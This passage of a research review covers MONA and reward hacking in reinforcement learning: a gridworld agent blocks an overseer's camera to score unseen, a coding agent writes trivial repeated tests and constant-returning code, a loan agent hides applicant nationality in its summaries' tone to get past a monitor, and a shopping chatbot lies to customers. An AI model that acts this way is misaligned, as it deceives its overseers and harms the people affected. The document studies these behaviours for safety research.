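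The table compares these two choices with the earlier one, in which A blocks the camera and the agent must either push B in unseen or turn back for A. The figures are calculated from the reward definitions for single choices by a one-step agent, not taken from the experiments.

| Noise ε | Worse of two ordinary moves scores higher | Agent makes the final push | Unseen push scores higher than turning back |
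|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 13% | 39% |

It therefore takes much more noise to remove the barrier to the hack than to make the agent incompetent. At ε = 0.1 the agent is almost helpless, but the overseer's 0.37 penalty for the unseen push still almost always outweighs the noise.

The outcome depends on whether the noise is redrawn at each time step. If every state has one fixed error, an agent that prefers moving into the wall to making the final push is stuck there, like the agent in the corridor. With a new error at each time step, it might finish after a few wasted moves.

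A longer horizon helps because real rewards replace part of the forecast. In the example, a five-step plan includes the +1 for the first box, a reward with no noise. But the benefit is limited because a longer horizon also gives the agent more end states to choose from, and so more favourable errors to select.

### Noisy approval compared with no approval

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether an agent might do better with no approval than with noisy approval. They set approval to zero everywhere and compared the result with perfect approval and very noisy approval (ε = 0.9) across the range of horizons. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than the agent with very noisy approval did.

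The paper interprets this as consistent with the idea behind MONA, in which the short horizon keeps the agent safe while approval makes it competent. That is a fair reading of the comparison between perfect approval and none, but it doesn't explain why adding a bad forecast should make an agent hack more, and not just behave clumsily, when noise with a mean of zero doesn't favour blocked cameras on average. Part of the answer may be that agents without approval often fail at short horizons, and an agent that never gets a box into the hole can't hack. The reward definitions also suggest two ways in which noise could lead to the hack, though both are inferences that the paper doesn't test.

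First, noise gives the agent a reason to put off finishing. The total for a finished episode is exact, and in the example it is at most 0.95. An unfinished plan ends in a state whose forecast may be far too high. With a horizon of eight steps, such plans are truly worth around 0.8, but at ε = 0.9 the best-looking of ten would score about 2.2 on average. The agent keeps moving boxes around in pursuit of these scores, and sometimes leaves one in the bottom row. An agent with the same horizon and no approval gains nothing from delay. Each extra step lowers its reward by 0.01, so it pushes in the nearest box as fast as it can, which usually ends the episode before a second box can count.

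Second, noise can hide the warning against an unseen score. Perfect approval drops from nearly 1 to about −0.4 when the agent pushes a box into the hole while the camera is blocked, which more than cancels the immediate reward. As the table shows, noise of 0.9 hides this drop in 39% of such choices. The episode then continues with one box in the hole. Approval doesn't guide the agent towards the other box, because the intended policy would wait, but the noise keeps the agent moving. If the second box ends up one push from the hole, the observed reward of 1 will nearly always outweigh the overseer's forecast for holding back.

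If this account is right, noise is dangerous here because the environment itself rewards bad behaviour. Good approval normally counteracts that reward, but noise weakens the approval and leaves the reward unchanged. If only the overseer gave rewards, the same noise would make the agent clumsy but would not push it towards this hack more than towards any other behaviour.

### Neural-network agents with noiseless approval

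Value iteration reads rewards and approval from a complete table, which no realistic agent has. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also trained a small neural network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. To turn PPO into MONA, they split each recorded episode into single steps, added noise-free approval to each step's reward, and trained on each step as if it were a complete episode.

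Heath gives the final rates from the released results of these runs:

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The runs used a discount factor of 1, so ordinary RL counted the reward for the second box in full, however late it came. The published training curves average ten trials per method, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain so large a contrast.

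MONA's agent might have avoided the hack only because it never came across it. To test this, the researchers started another set of runs from a policy that always hacked. An agent that starts this way will stop hacking only if the hack scores worse than the alternatives. MONA training removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it had needed from scratch. In the earlier example, the agent kept reaching the position with A in front of the camera and B above the hole, where its usual push scored 0.56 and turning back scored 0.93. The paper plots the best of three runs but describes all three as similar. The researchers chose the best run by observed reward, which would if anything favour a run that was still hacking.

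These runs don't extend the noise results to neural networks, where noise might do less harm. A network will treat a board with the boxes one square apart much like a board with them two squares apart, so independent errors on neighbouring states would partly cancel as it learned. Fresh noise would cancel further with repetition. At ε = 0.1, the gap of 0.02 would reach twice its standard error after about 200 judgements of each move, and according to Heath the original runs lasted around a million steps. At ε = 0.9, it would take about 16,000 judgements, which even a run of that length could provide only for moves in the most common positions.

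### Independent errors and patterned ones

Independent Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every state. A human or a model that judges actions is more likely to misjudge a whole class of situations for the same reason, and a much smaller average error can then do as much harm. Suppose an overseer adds 0.4 to its rating of every state in which one box has already gone in, perhaps because a delivered box looks like success. Roughly one arrangement in eight is of this kind, so the average size of the error over the board is about 0.05, compared with 0.72 for Gaussian noise at ε = 0.9. Yet the patterned error outweighs the warning of 0.37 and makes the agent choose the unseen push every time, while the noise makes it do so 39% of the time. A neural network would not average the patterned error away, because neighbouring states share it.

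Such an overseer would lead a one-step agent only halfway into the hack, since the agent would still have to find the second box by chance. An overseer who also believed that two boxes were better than one would lead it the rest of the way. Both overseers' errors could have the same standard deviation as an erratic overseer's, and the sweep varied only the standard deviation. Heath tried other kinds of approval in the same gridworld, including approval learned from data, whose errors need not be independent.

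The approval in the sweep was also a fixed table that the agent could not influence. The overseer assigned a value to the true position of every box, so the agent could not hide anything from the overseer by blocking the camera. A real overseer might rely on the same camera. After an unseen score, the picture would still show a box in the bottom row and none in the hole, and an overseer who judged from it might forecast a value near 1 when the correct value is −0.43.

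## Can approval become more accurate and less safe at the same time?

When the specified reward favours something the designer doesn't want, approval that predicts that reward more accurately can be less safe. In the gridworld, an overseer who might misread a blocked camera could wait for the end of the episode instead of guessing. But the full hack returns about twice as much as the intended behaviour, so approval based on the observed return would teach the agent to hack. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with language models in two two-step tasks. In the first, an overseer that ignored much of what matters still helped produce good work. In the second, approval based on the results of a later step brought back a hack that MONA had prevented with a cruder overseer.

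### Incomplete approval in test-driven development

In the programming task, a model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with 649 Python problems for training and another 500 for evaluation. The model could already solve such problems, so to leave room for RL to improve it, they told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution.

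The overseer of the tests was a frozen Gemini model, which training didn't change. It gave a test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 points if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The average score was the main part of the reward for writing tests. The overseer ignored coverage, which is how much of the required behaviour the tests check together, so ten copies of one correct test scored as well as ten different correct tests. The reward for the code was the fraction of the trained model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

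MONA and ordinary RL used the same scores, and the test score served as MONA's approval. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score, so under ordinary RL a perfect set of tests added only 0.1 to the return, while code that passed all the tests added 1.

The hack developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better code, but the ordinary RL agent was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, it tested single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary RL agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its code returned the list unchanged, and leaving out the sorting function saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training,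 the agent usually repeated one test and returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less observed reward on average, but its code passed more of the high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

The overseer consistently ignores test coverage, but this error did little harm under MONA. Thorough and trivial tests could earn the same approval, and the main reason to prefer trivial ones, that they make the reward for the code easier to get, lay beyond the agent's horizon. The overseer probably still favours simple tests slightly, because they are easier to get right and both agents made mistakes in their tests' expected outputs. A MONA agent that started out writing less thorough tests would have had little reason to improve their coverage.

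### Loan decisions and a forbidden clue

The second task tests whether an agent uses information that it should ignore. The model reads an invented loan application and summarises the relevant factors. Then, seeing only its own summary, it accepts or rejects the application. The designer wants decisions that don't depend on the applicant's nationality, but the reward comes from deliberately biased labels. To make them, the researchers marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then flipped a random 30% of these labels and made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and all the others English. The final label therefore always matches nationality, but it matches the comparison of income and expenses only 70% of the time.

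A decision earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Without nationality, the best an agent can do is follow cash flow, for an average reward of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The agent can earn 1 if it uses nationality, so an average clearly above 0.4 is a sign that it has found a way to do so.

A frozen Gemini model monitored the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality, even an indirect one, by up to 1 point. Penalties stayed below 0.002 under both training methods. The MONA agent received a reward of about 0.4, while the ordinary RL agent received far more. To test whether nationality explained the difference, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application and kept the label the same. The ordinary RL agent's reward dropped sharply, but the MONA agent's hardly changed. The ordinary RL agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone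 of its summaries, which the monitor did not detect.

The monitor made little difference. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary RL agent still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before RL. Because the monitor gave almost every summary the same score, MONA's success in this task is evidence for the short horizon but provides little evidence about the value of approval.

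### Approval from a frozen model's decisions

A monitor that only looks for mentions of nationality can't tell a useful summary from a useless one. To reward useful summaries, Farquhar and colleagues gave each one to a frozen language model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the reward for its decision as approval. They call this grounded approval. Training remained short-sighted, because the summary earned no credit for the agent's own later decision. The hack still returned, with the agent learning to slant its summaries according to nationality and the frozen model's decisions following the slant. The nationality test confirmed the cause.

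Suppose the frozen model matches the label with probability p. The expected approval for a summary is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

With neutral summaries, p averages at most 0.7, which gives an approval of 0.4. If slanting the summary raised p to a hypothetical 0.85, approval would rise to 0.7. The agent receives this extra approval in the same step that it writes the summary, so a short horizon doesn't remove the incentive to slant it. The hack still takes two steps, but the frozen model now performs the second, and approval rewards the agent for setting it up.

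Grounded approval is an unbiased forecast of the specified reward. Each decision earns either 1 or −1, so a single score is a very rough estimate. Around an average of 0.4, its standard deviation is 0.92, about the same as the largest noise in the gridworld comparison. But this error can be drawn afresh at each decision, so it averages out over training and leaves the frozen model's true expected reward. Theorem C.4 assumes this kind of approval, with the frozen model as the expert. However, the theorem's guarantee covers only the specified reward, which in this task favors discrimination. The frozen model had no training in the hack and only had to reject more applicants whose summaries sounded discouraging.

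An overseer who read the summaries and judged whether they looked fair and useful would predict the specified reward less well. It would have no reason to expect gloomier summaries for English applicants to lead to higher reward, so it would not favor them. If the specified reward matched the intended one, as it does in chess, this ignorance would only be a disadvantage, and grounded approval would be better.

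The researchers also tested whether the hack under ordinary RL depended on coordination between the two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to a frozen decision-maker and compared its reward with the agent's own. Early in training the agent had only a small advantage, which suggests that its hack relied on how any reader would react to the tone. By the end, the frozen model earned only about half as much as the agent from the same summaries, because the agent had learned to read its own signals better than an untrained reader could. Grounded approval can teach the early form of the hack but gives the agent no reason to develop the later one, since the reader never learns.

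### Six ways to build approval

The paper sets out six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer arrives at its approval | Strategies that can earn approval |
|---|---|
| It predicts how it would finish the task itself after this action | Those that the overseer could carry out |
| It predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Those that the overseer can understand |
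| It asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Those that the predictor can understand, including hacks it doesn't report |
| It finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | Those that the overseer might complete, knowingly or not |
| It lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Anything that works in the simulator |
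| It lets the agent finish the task in reality and repeats RL's own calculation | Anything that ordinary RL would reinforce |

An overseer who only approves plans it could carry out itself gives up much of what a more capable agent could offer. Evaluating a plan is usually easier than executing it, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting how useful the agent's action will be is often the right approach. They class the approval in their main language-model experiments as this kind of prediction. The agent can also explain its action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely.

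A prediction market can reintroduce a hack even if nobody observes an outcome. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the forecast. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high. Any sufficiently good forecast of a flawed reward therefore creates this danger, and observing outcomes is only the most direct way to get such a forecast.

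When the overseer finishes the task itself, the agent can gain by nudging the overseer towards the second half of a hack. The paper gives the example of grounded approval, where a frozen model takes the overseer's place. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, it can't earn approval for exploiting real-world features that the simulator leaves out. This gives some protection, but ordinary RL in the simulator would give the same protection.

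The order is only approximate because safety depends heavily on who makes the forecast. In the gridworld, an overseer who finished every episode in the intended way would never push in a second box, so their approval would give no credit for one. A market that paid out on the observed reward would give credit for the second box as soon as traders expected the agent to go for it, although the paper ranks markets as safer. Approval can also use some results and remain safe. The gridworld overseer scored the position that each move led to, and with exact forecasts of the intended reward, this prevented the hack.

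Farquhar and colleagues left to later work the question of which way of constructing approval best balances safety and performance in realistic settings. Heath treats this as MONA's main open problem because the method turns into ordinary RL as approval depends more on outcomes.

### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that overseers should give feedback after seeing the consequences, because an agent can influence their forecasts. Their main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer who rates the conversation as soon as it ends can only rate how good the purchase seems, and the chatbot can make it seem better by exaggerating. They model this rating as the customer's expected utility under the customer's own beliefs, which depend on what the chatbot said.

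In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate a conversation. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a separate world model generates the result. The world model can make mistakes, but if its prompt leaves out the conversation, the chatbot cannot exploit those mistakes by pushing them in its own favour.

In the experiments, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, simulated the customers, outcomes and ratings used for training. Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered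 true utility below zero. It told one customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the three televisions had one, when none did. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and true utility.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
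| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A designer who looked only at the first row would have found nothing to choose between the two chatbots.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that this kind of sycophancy is a single-step hack, and that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step ones. They cite grounded approval as an example. For future superhuman models, they think it is safer to rely on foresight and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is a family of methods that help overseers judge work they could not judge unaided.

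The shopping and loan experiments are alike in that a model writes a text, someone acts on it, and the result determines the approval. Judging in hindsight helped in the shopping experiment because the result measured what the customer wanted, and the chatbot couldn't change which features a television had. It did harm in the loan experiment because the result measured agreement with biased labels. A designer who uses hindsight therefore has to trust the measure of the outcome instead of the overseer's forecast.

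In the shop experiment, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their hindsight ratings could not reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of long, multi-stage processes, where multi-step hacks are most likely. Their results make a good case for using hindsight when advice has a prompt, checkable outcome, but are weak evidence for using it in long tasks with a doubtful reward.

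### The dispute over MONA's performance cost

MONA keeps outcomes out of approval, so almost by definition it earns less observed reward than ordinary RL, and it gives up some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

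In their paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time. They recommended better monitoring first, but warned against training on the monitor's verdicts with ordinary RL, because a capable agent may learn to evade the monitor. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

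Their language-model experiments can't show how large the performance loss would be on other tasks. Both tasks contain a hack by design, so giving up observed reward improved the result the designer wanted. The loss would appear in tasks where the specified reward is right and the best strategy surprises the overseer, but the experiments included no such task.

Critics discussed the question in comments on the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's guide *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* (2025). One critic argued that if developers can see that long-term optimisation is causing hacks, they will shorten the horizon without prompting from safety researchers. If they can't see the hacks, they need some other reason to accept a less capable model. The critic doubted that the models laboratories would use to speed up safety research would have invisible long-term hacks, and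 so thought developers should put the same effort into other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. The critic would reconsider if MONA's drawbacks proved tiny, or if there were decent evidence that it prevents invisible hacks with catastrophic consequences.

One of MONA's developers replied that people may notice the damage without recognising its cause. For example, ordinary RL might teach a coding agent to leave out error checks because programs run faster without them. The company would see errors once the code was in use and attribute them to the difficulty of anticipating everything. If it then tried MONA, it might find that the new agent's code caused fewer bugs, even though nobody had identified the hack. The critic found this plausible, and thought it would become much more likely once long-term optimisation began to cause failures in real products.

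The critic's argument is strong for hacks that developers can recognise and correct, but the loan task shows how much they may need to know to recognise one. The ordinary RL agent's high score revealed the hack only because the researchers had built the data and knew that an honest agent could not score above 0.4. A lender with real applications would have seen accurate decisions and no alarm from the monitor.

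Both sides agreed that the size of MONA's disadvantage was unknown. The developer said that running MONA had been about as hard as running ordinary RL, and that the biggest open question was how to provide approval that makes the model perform well. The developer didn't think anyone had tried to answer that question yet, and expected that if a company waited until reward hacking caused trouble, its first attempt at MONA would perform badly.

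## What happens when approval is learned from data instead of given?

In the gridworld experiments, a program computed approval from a full solution of the task. Real overseers don't have such a solution, and a designer who needs many judgements will usually collect a smaller number and fit a model to them. In March 2026, Heath published a pilot study of learned approval in Camera Dropbox. The agent trained with the best learned overseer never hacked the reward when tested, but it seldom completed the task.

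### Two classifiers and their difference

Heath's learned overseer consists of two classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a case is to belong to some class. Both receive the time step, the state of the board and the agent's action. One estimates the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval for an action is the difference:

approval = P(intended) − P(hacking).

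Heath fitted the classifiers to 512 or 2,048 samples from recorded episodes. Just under 2,000 board arrangements, four moves and 50 time steps make nearly 400,000 possible cases, so the classifiers must mostly classify cases they haven't seen. They are logistic classifiers, which multiply each feature of a case by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. Such a model can learn that a box in the bottom row makes a hack more likely, but not that this depends on where the other box is, unless somebody supplies the combination as a feature. These errors persist and affect whole groups of similar positions, so they resemble the patterned errors discussed earlier more than Gaussian noise.

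The second classifier also needs labelled examples of hacking. In a gridworld, the program that runs the game can supply the labels. But MONA is mainly meant for hacks that overseers don't recognise, and there would be no labels for those.

The study's software offers five kinds of approval. Oracle approval is exact. Noisy and misspecified approval distort it in simple ways, and the other two kinds come from the classifiers, with and without calibration. Heath's comparison of the main results gives no rates for noisy or misspecified approval, so it doesn't show which distortion does more harm.

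### What calibration can and can't do

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, hacking should follow in about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance of hacking. Heath's best run used sigmoid calibration, which takes the classifier's raw score z and uses labelled examples to choose two numbers, a and b, so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

fits the frequencies as well as possible. With a above zero, this never changes the order in which one classifier ranks the cases. It can change the order of the approval scores, because approval subtracts one probability from another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifiers give one action a 0.9 chance of intended behaviour and a 0.6 chance of hacking, and another action 0.6 and 0.2. The second action has the higher approval, 0.4 against 0.3. If the hacking classifier exaggerates, and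 calibration lowers its estimates to 0.15 and 0.05, the first action leads by 0.75 to 0.55.

The size of the scores matters too, because the agent weighs approval against the reward from the environment. Pushing a box into the hole unseen earns 0.99 immediately, while an ordinary move earns −0.01. If approval and reward have equal weight, a one-step agent will avoid the push only if its approval score is more than 1 below the alternative's. Confident classifiers might give the alternative 0.7 and the push −0.8, and the agent would not push. Less confident ones might give them 0.1 and −0.4, and the agent would push even though the overseer ranked the two actions correctly.

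A classifier can be calibrated and still tell the agent nothing useful. If 10% of the samples show intended behaviour, a classifier that answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated. Two such classifiers would give every action the same approval, so the agent would learn nothing from it. Calibration also holds only for behaviour like that in the samples, and the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes a system called WebRL that trains its reward model on the agent's current behaviour, which leaves less of a mismatch to exploit. Keeping such judges reliable under sustained training is still an open problem, according to the survey.

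### A restrained agent or an untrained one?

Heath's best run used a one-step agent, 512 samples and 1,536 training steps. The agent showed no hacking and behaved as intended in 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent with exact approval. The overseer may have restrained the agent by giving low approval to moves that resembled a hack and to many useful moves. Alternatively, the training signal may have been too weak to teach the agent much, and Heath notes that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". Heath considers both explanations but leans towards too little training.

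The average return, measured by the intended reward, was −0.363, which also suggests that the agent had learned little. An episode in which no box goes in has a return of −0.50. If all the unsuccessful episodes ended that way, the successful ones must have averaged about 0.65, which means they took around 35 steps, compared with five in the example in the previous gridworld section. The agent seems to have wandered about even when it succeeded. A one-step agent with the same approval for every action would behave much like this, because it would learn the final push from the environment but have nothing to guide it to the right position.

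If most episodes ran to the 50-step limit, 1,536 steps amount to about 31 episodes. Heath's runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath ran most settings only once, and results could vary even between runs with the same random seed. The 11.9% is also the best result from a sweep, so a repeat would probably score lower.

The 99.9% figure is also not a like-for-like comparison. Heath took it from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released and did not retrain the original agents in full. Heath's own training program uses a different neural network and rescales the rewards. Some of the gap could come from these changes or from the short training rather than from the learned approval.

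Three control runs would help explain the results of Heath's program. If exact approval also produced about 12% intended behaviour after 1,536 steps, the classifiers would not be the cause of the poor performance. If ordinary RL produced no hacks in the same number of steps, the absence of hacking would not be evidence about the overseer. A run with constant approval would show whether the classifiers contributed anything.

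The most informative control would start from an agent that always hacks, as Farquhar and colleagues did with exact approval. Such an agent already knows how to move boxes, so if it stopped hacking, the reason wouldn't be that it had never learned to move them. If learned approval led it to deliver one box and stop, the overseer would have both restrained and taught it. If the agent stopped delivering boxes altogether, the approval would be suppressing good and bad behaviour alike. If it still hacked after long training, the overseer would have failed to restrain it. Another test needs no training. The board is small enough to check, for every position where an unseen push is possible, whether the difference in approval exceeds 1.

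### Turning an overseer's doubt into zero reward

An overseer that is unsure could also withhold its opinion. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, built this into the reward for agents that learned from the judgements of language models. They sampled pairs of consecutive states and asked a language model whether moving from the first to the second was good. They then fitted a neural network that gives every state a score σ, such that the probability of preferring state b to state a is

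P(b over a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(σ(b) − σ(a))).

The agent's reward for a step is the rise in score from the old state to the new one.

If the language model compares the same two states several times and prefers b in a share c of its answers, the best fit for that pair alone scores b higher than the other state by ln(c / (1 − c)). A step from the other state to b then earns 2.2 if c is 0.9, 0.4 if c is 0.6, and nothing if c is 0.5, so contradictory answers reduce the reward towards zero. Without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel, so an agent can't gain reward by walking in circles, but it can still gain reward by ending up in a state that the language model consistently overrates.

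The researchers used three simulated robot tasks and three gridworlds, in which an agent had to reach a goal past zero, one or two locked doors. They could check the judgements in the gridworlds. Each cell of the table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, first by the language model and then by the fitted scores.

| Language model | No lock | One lock | Two locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69%, 77% | 54%, 55% | 58%, 66% |
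| Mixtral | 76%, 89% | 65%, 74% | 60%, 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93%, 98% | 89%, 97% | 90%, 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100%, 100% | 98%, 98% | 99%, 99% |

The fitted scores were often more accurate than the judgements they were fitted to, presumably because errors on similar pairs partly cancelled. With one judgement per pair, agents learned to solve all three gridworlds when the judgements came from either of the two stronger language models. With the two weaker models, no agent learned to solve the tasks with locks, whether its reward was the increase in score or the score itself.

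Asking about each pair repeatedly helped a lot when the errors were artificial. In the gridworld with two locks, Lin and colleagues added random errors to correct rankings until only 60% were right. With one answer per pair, the agents earned almost nothing, but with ten they came close to the best possible return. If ten answers are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right for 63% of pairs and wrong for 17%, and the other 20% are ties. Ties earn no reward, and wrong majorities earn little because they are usually narrow.

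The errors were independent because the experimenters drew them afresh for each of the ten answers. If a language model makes the same error every time, the method will treat ten identical wrong answers as certain. The test with real repeated answers used Mixtral, which the researchers chose because it contradicted itself most. Using five answers per pair sped up learning and raised returns in all the tasks they compared, most of all in the gridworld with one lock.

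Repetition would not have helped with an error in Hopper, a task where a one-legged robot must move forward without falling. The prompt asked the language models to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. The researchers think this led the weaker models to reward speeding up when steady forward movement would have been enough.

In Lin and colleagues' tasks, an agent whose overseer has no opinion stays unskilled, and the failure is visible in its return. In Camera Dropbox, if the overseer gave zero approval to every available move, nothing would offset the agent's reward for an unseen push. Zero approval is therefore a safe default only if the agent's other rewards are harmless.

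In another experiment from the same year, a lack of approval did little harm. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) added simulated reward models to an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which reward is rare. The agent learned more slowly with models that sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour than with no added model. But it also received a reward for exploring, so it still had something useful to learn from without the added model.

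### Learned judges for phone and robot agents

Later studies have trained agents on realistic multi-step tasks with AI judges, though generally with ordinary RL and a verdict on the finished attempt. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, trained an agent to operate Android apps. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. Only the source of the verdicts differed between the runs:

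| Source of verdicts | Accuracy of verdicts | Best success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Agents trained on more accurate verdicts performed better, but the agent in the top row had an advantage because the rule-based checker used to train it also measured its final success. It had therefore learned to meet that checker's criteria, including any mistaken ones. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but 94% of the attempts that GPT-5.2 accepted were real successes, against 80% for Qwen. This may explain why the agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts did better. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks when compared at the end of training instead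 of at their best.

A robot experiment shows how an exploited overseer differs from an uninformative one. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to judge videos of a simulated robot arm fitting a nut. The model often reported success too early. The agent collected more and more reward during training but never completed the task. An untrained agent would have had low approval as well as low success, so it would be worth comparing the agent's approval with its success rate in Heath's pilot.

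Gumbsch and colleagues improved the judge by having a second model rewrite its instructions, using three expert demonstrations per task in the simulations. They counted errors on short clips from the demonstrations and weighted false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives. For a task in which the arm moves a can, the false positive rate fell from 26.1% to 0%, while the false negative rate rose from 0% to 31.2%. Youden's index therefore fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69, yet agents learned the task much better with the new instructions. This may be partly because the clips showed expert behavior, whereas the agent could seek out situations in which the old judge was wrong. The agents also had demonstrations to learn from, so they could probably miss some rewards and still learn.

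In *VLAW* (2026), another robotics paper, the judge accepted too many failed attempts when asked a plain yes-or-no question, so the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

A judge can be too strict to train an agent. If it rejects everything, it never rewards a hack, but an agent trained only on its verdicts wouldn't learn the task either. In the search by Gumbsch and colleagues, some rewritten instructions made the judge reject everything, and the search rarely recovered after finding such instructions. The team ran the search ten times for each task and kept the best instructions.

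## What does theory predict when a language model is trained on error-prone approval?

The experiments with learned judges don't show how much error an agent can tolerate, because the judges differed in several ways at once. Rad and colleagues isolate the effect of the two error rates in theory. For language models trained with GRPO, they derive an equation for how fast the share of bad answers changes when the verifier makes random mistakes. Whether the share shrinks or grows depends on the sign of Youden's index J. They also conclude that as long as J is above zero, noise changes the speed of training but not its eventual outcome ("rate, not fate"). This second conclusion needs more qualification than the first.

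### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. As Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, explains, the method follows PPO but replaces the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards with a comparison between answers. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example eight.
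2. The verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0. Suppose it accepts two of the eight.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group mean, 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for each accepted answer and −0.25 for each rejected one.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.43. The results, 1.73 and −0.58, are the answers' advantages.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

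Practical versions also keep PPO's limit on the size of each update. Rad and colleagues show that this limit doesn't affect the average direction of learning if the steps are small.

The division in step 4 gives more weight to whichever verdict is rare. If the verifier accepts only one answer in eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If it accepts seven, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the rejected one has −2.65. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers from a small Qwen model to each of 24,998 mathematics questions, and all eight verdicts agreed in about 65% of the groups.

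### Why a constant false positive rate cancels

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so J is 0.5, and half of the model's answers are good. The average verdict is 0.80 for a good answer, 0.30 for a bad one and 0.55 overall. Subtracting the overall average leaves good answers with +0.25 on average and bad ones with −0.25. A stricter verifier that accepts 60% of good answers and 10% of bad ones has an overall average of 0.35, and subtracting it gives the same +0.25 and −0.25.

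The general derivation takes three lines. Write f for the false positive rate and p for the probability that the model gives a bad answer. The average verdict is f for a bad answer and f + J for a good one, so the overall average is f + J(1 − p). Subtracting it gives

good answers: Jp
bad answers: −J(1 − p)

The false positive rate has dropped out, and the gap between the two is J.

It comes back in the next step, because the standard deviation depends on how often the verifier accepts answers of any kind. If q is that overall acceptance rate, then

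σ = √(q(1 − q)),

and the gap in average advantage between good and bad answers is J/σ. In the example σ is 0.497, so the gap is 1.005. A perfect verifier would give σ = 0.5 and a gap of 2. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, arrive at the same factor in their own analysis.

### The equation for bad answers

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into a speed:

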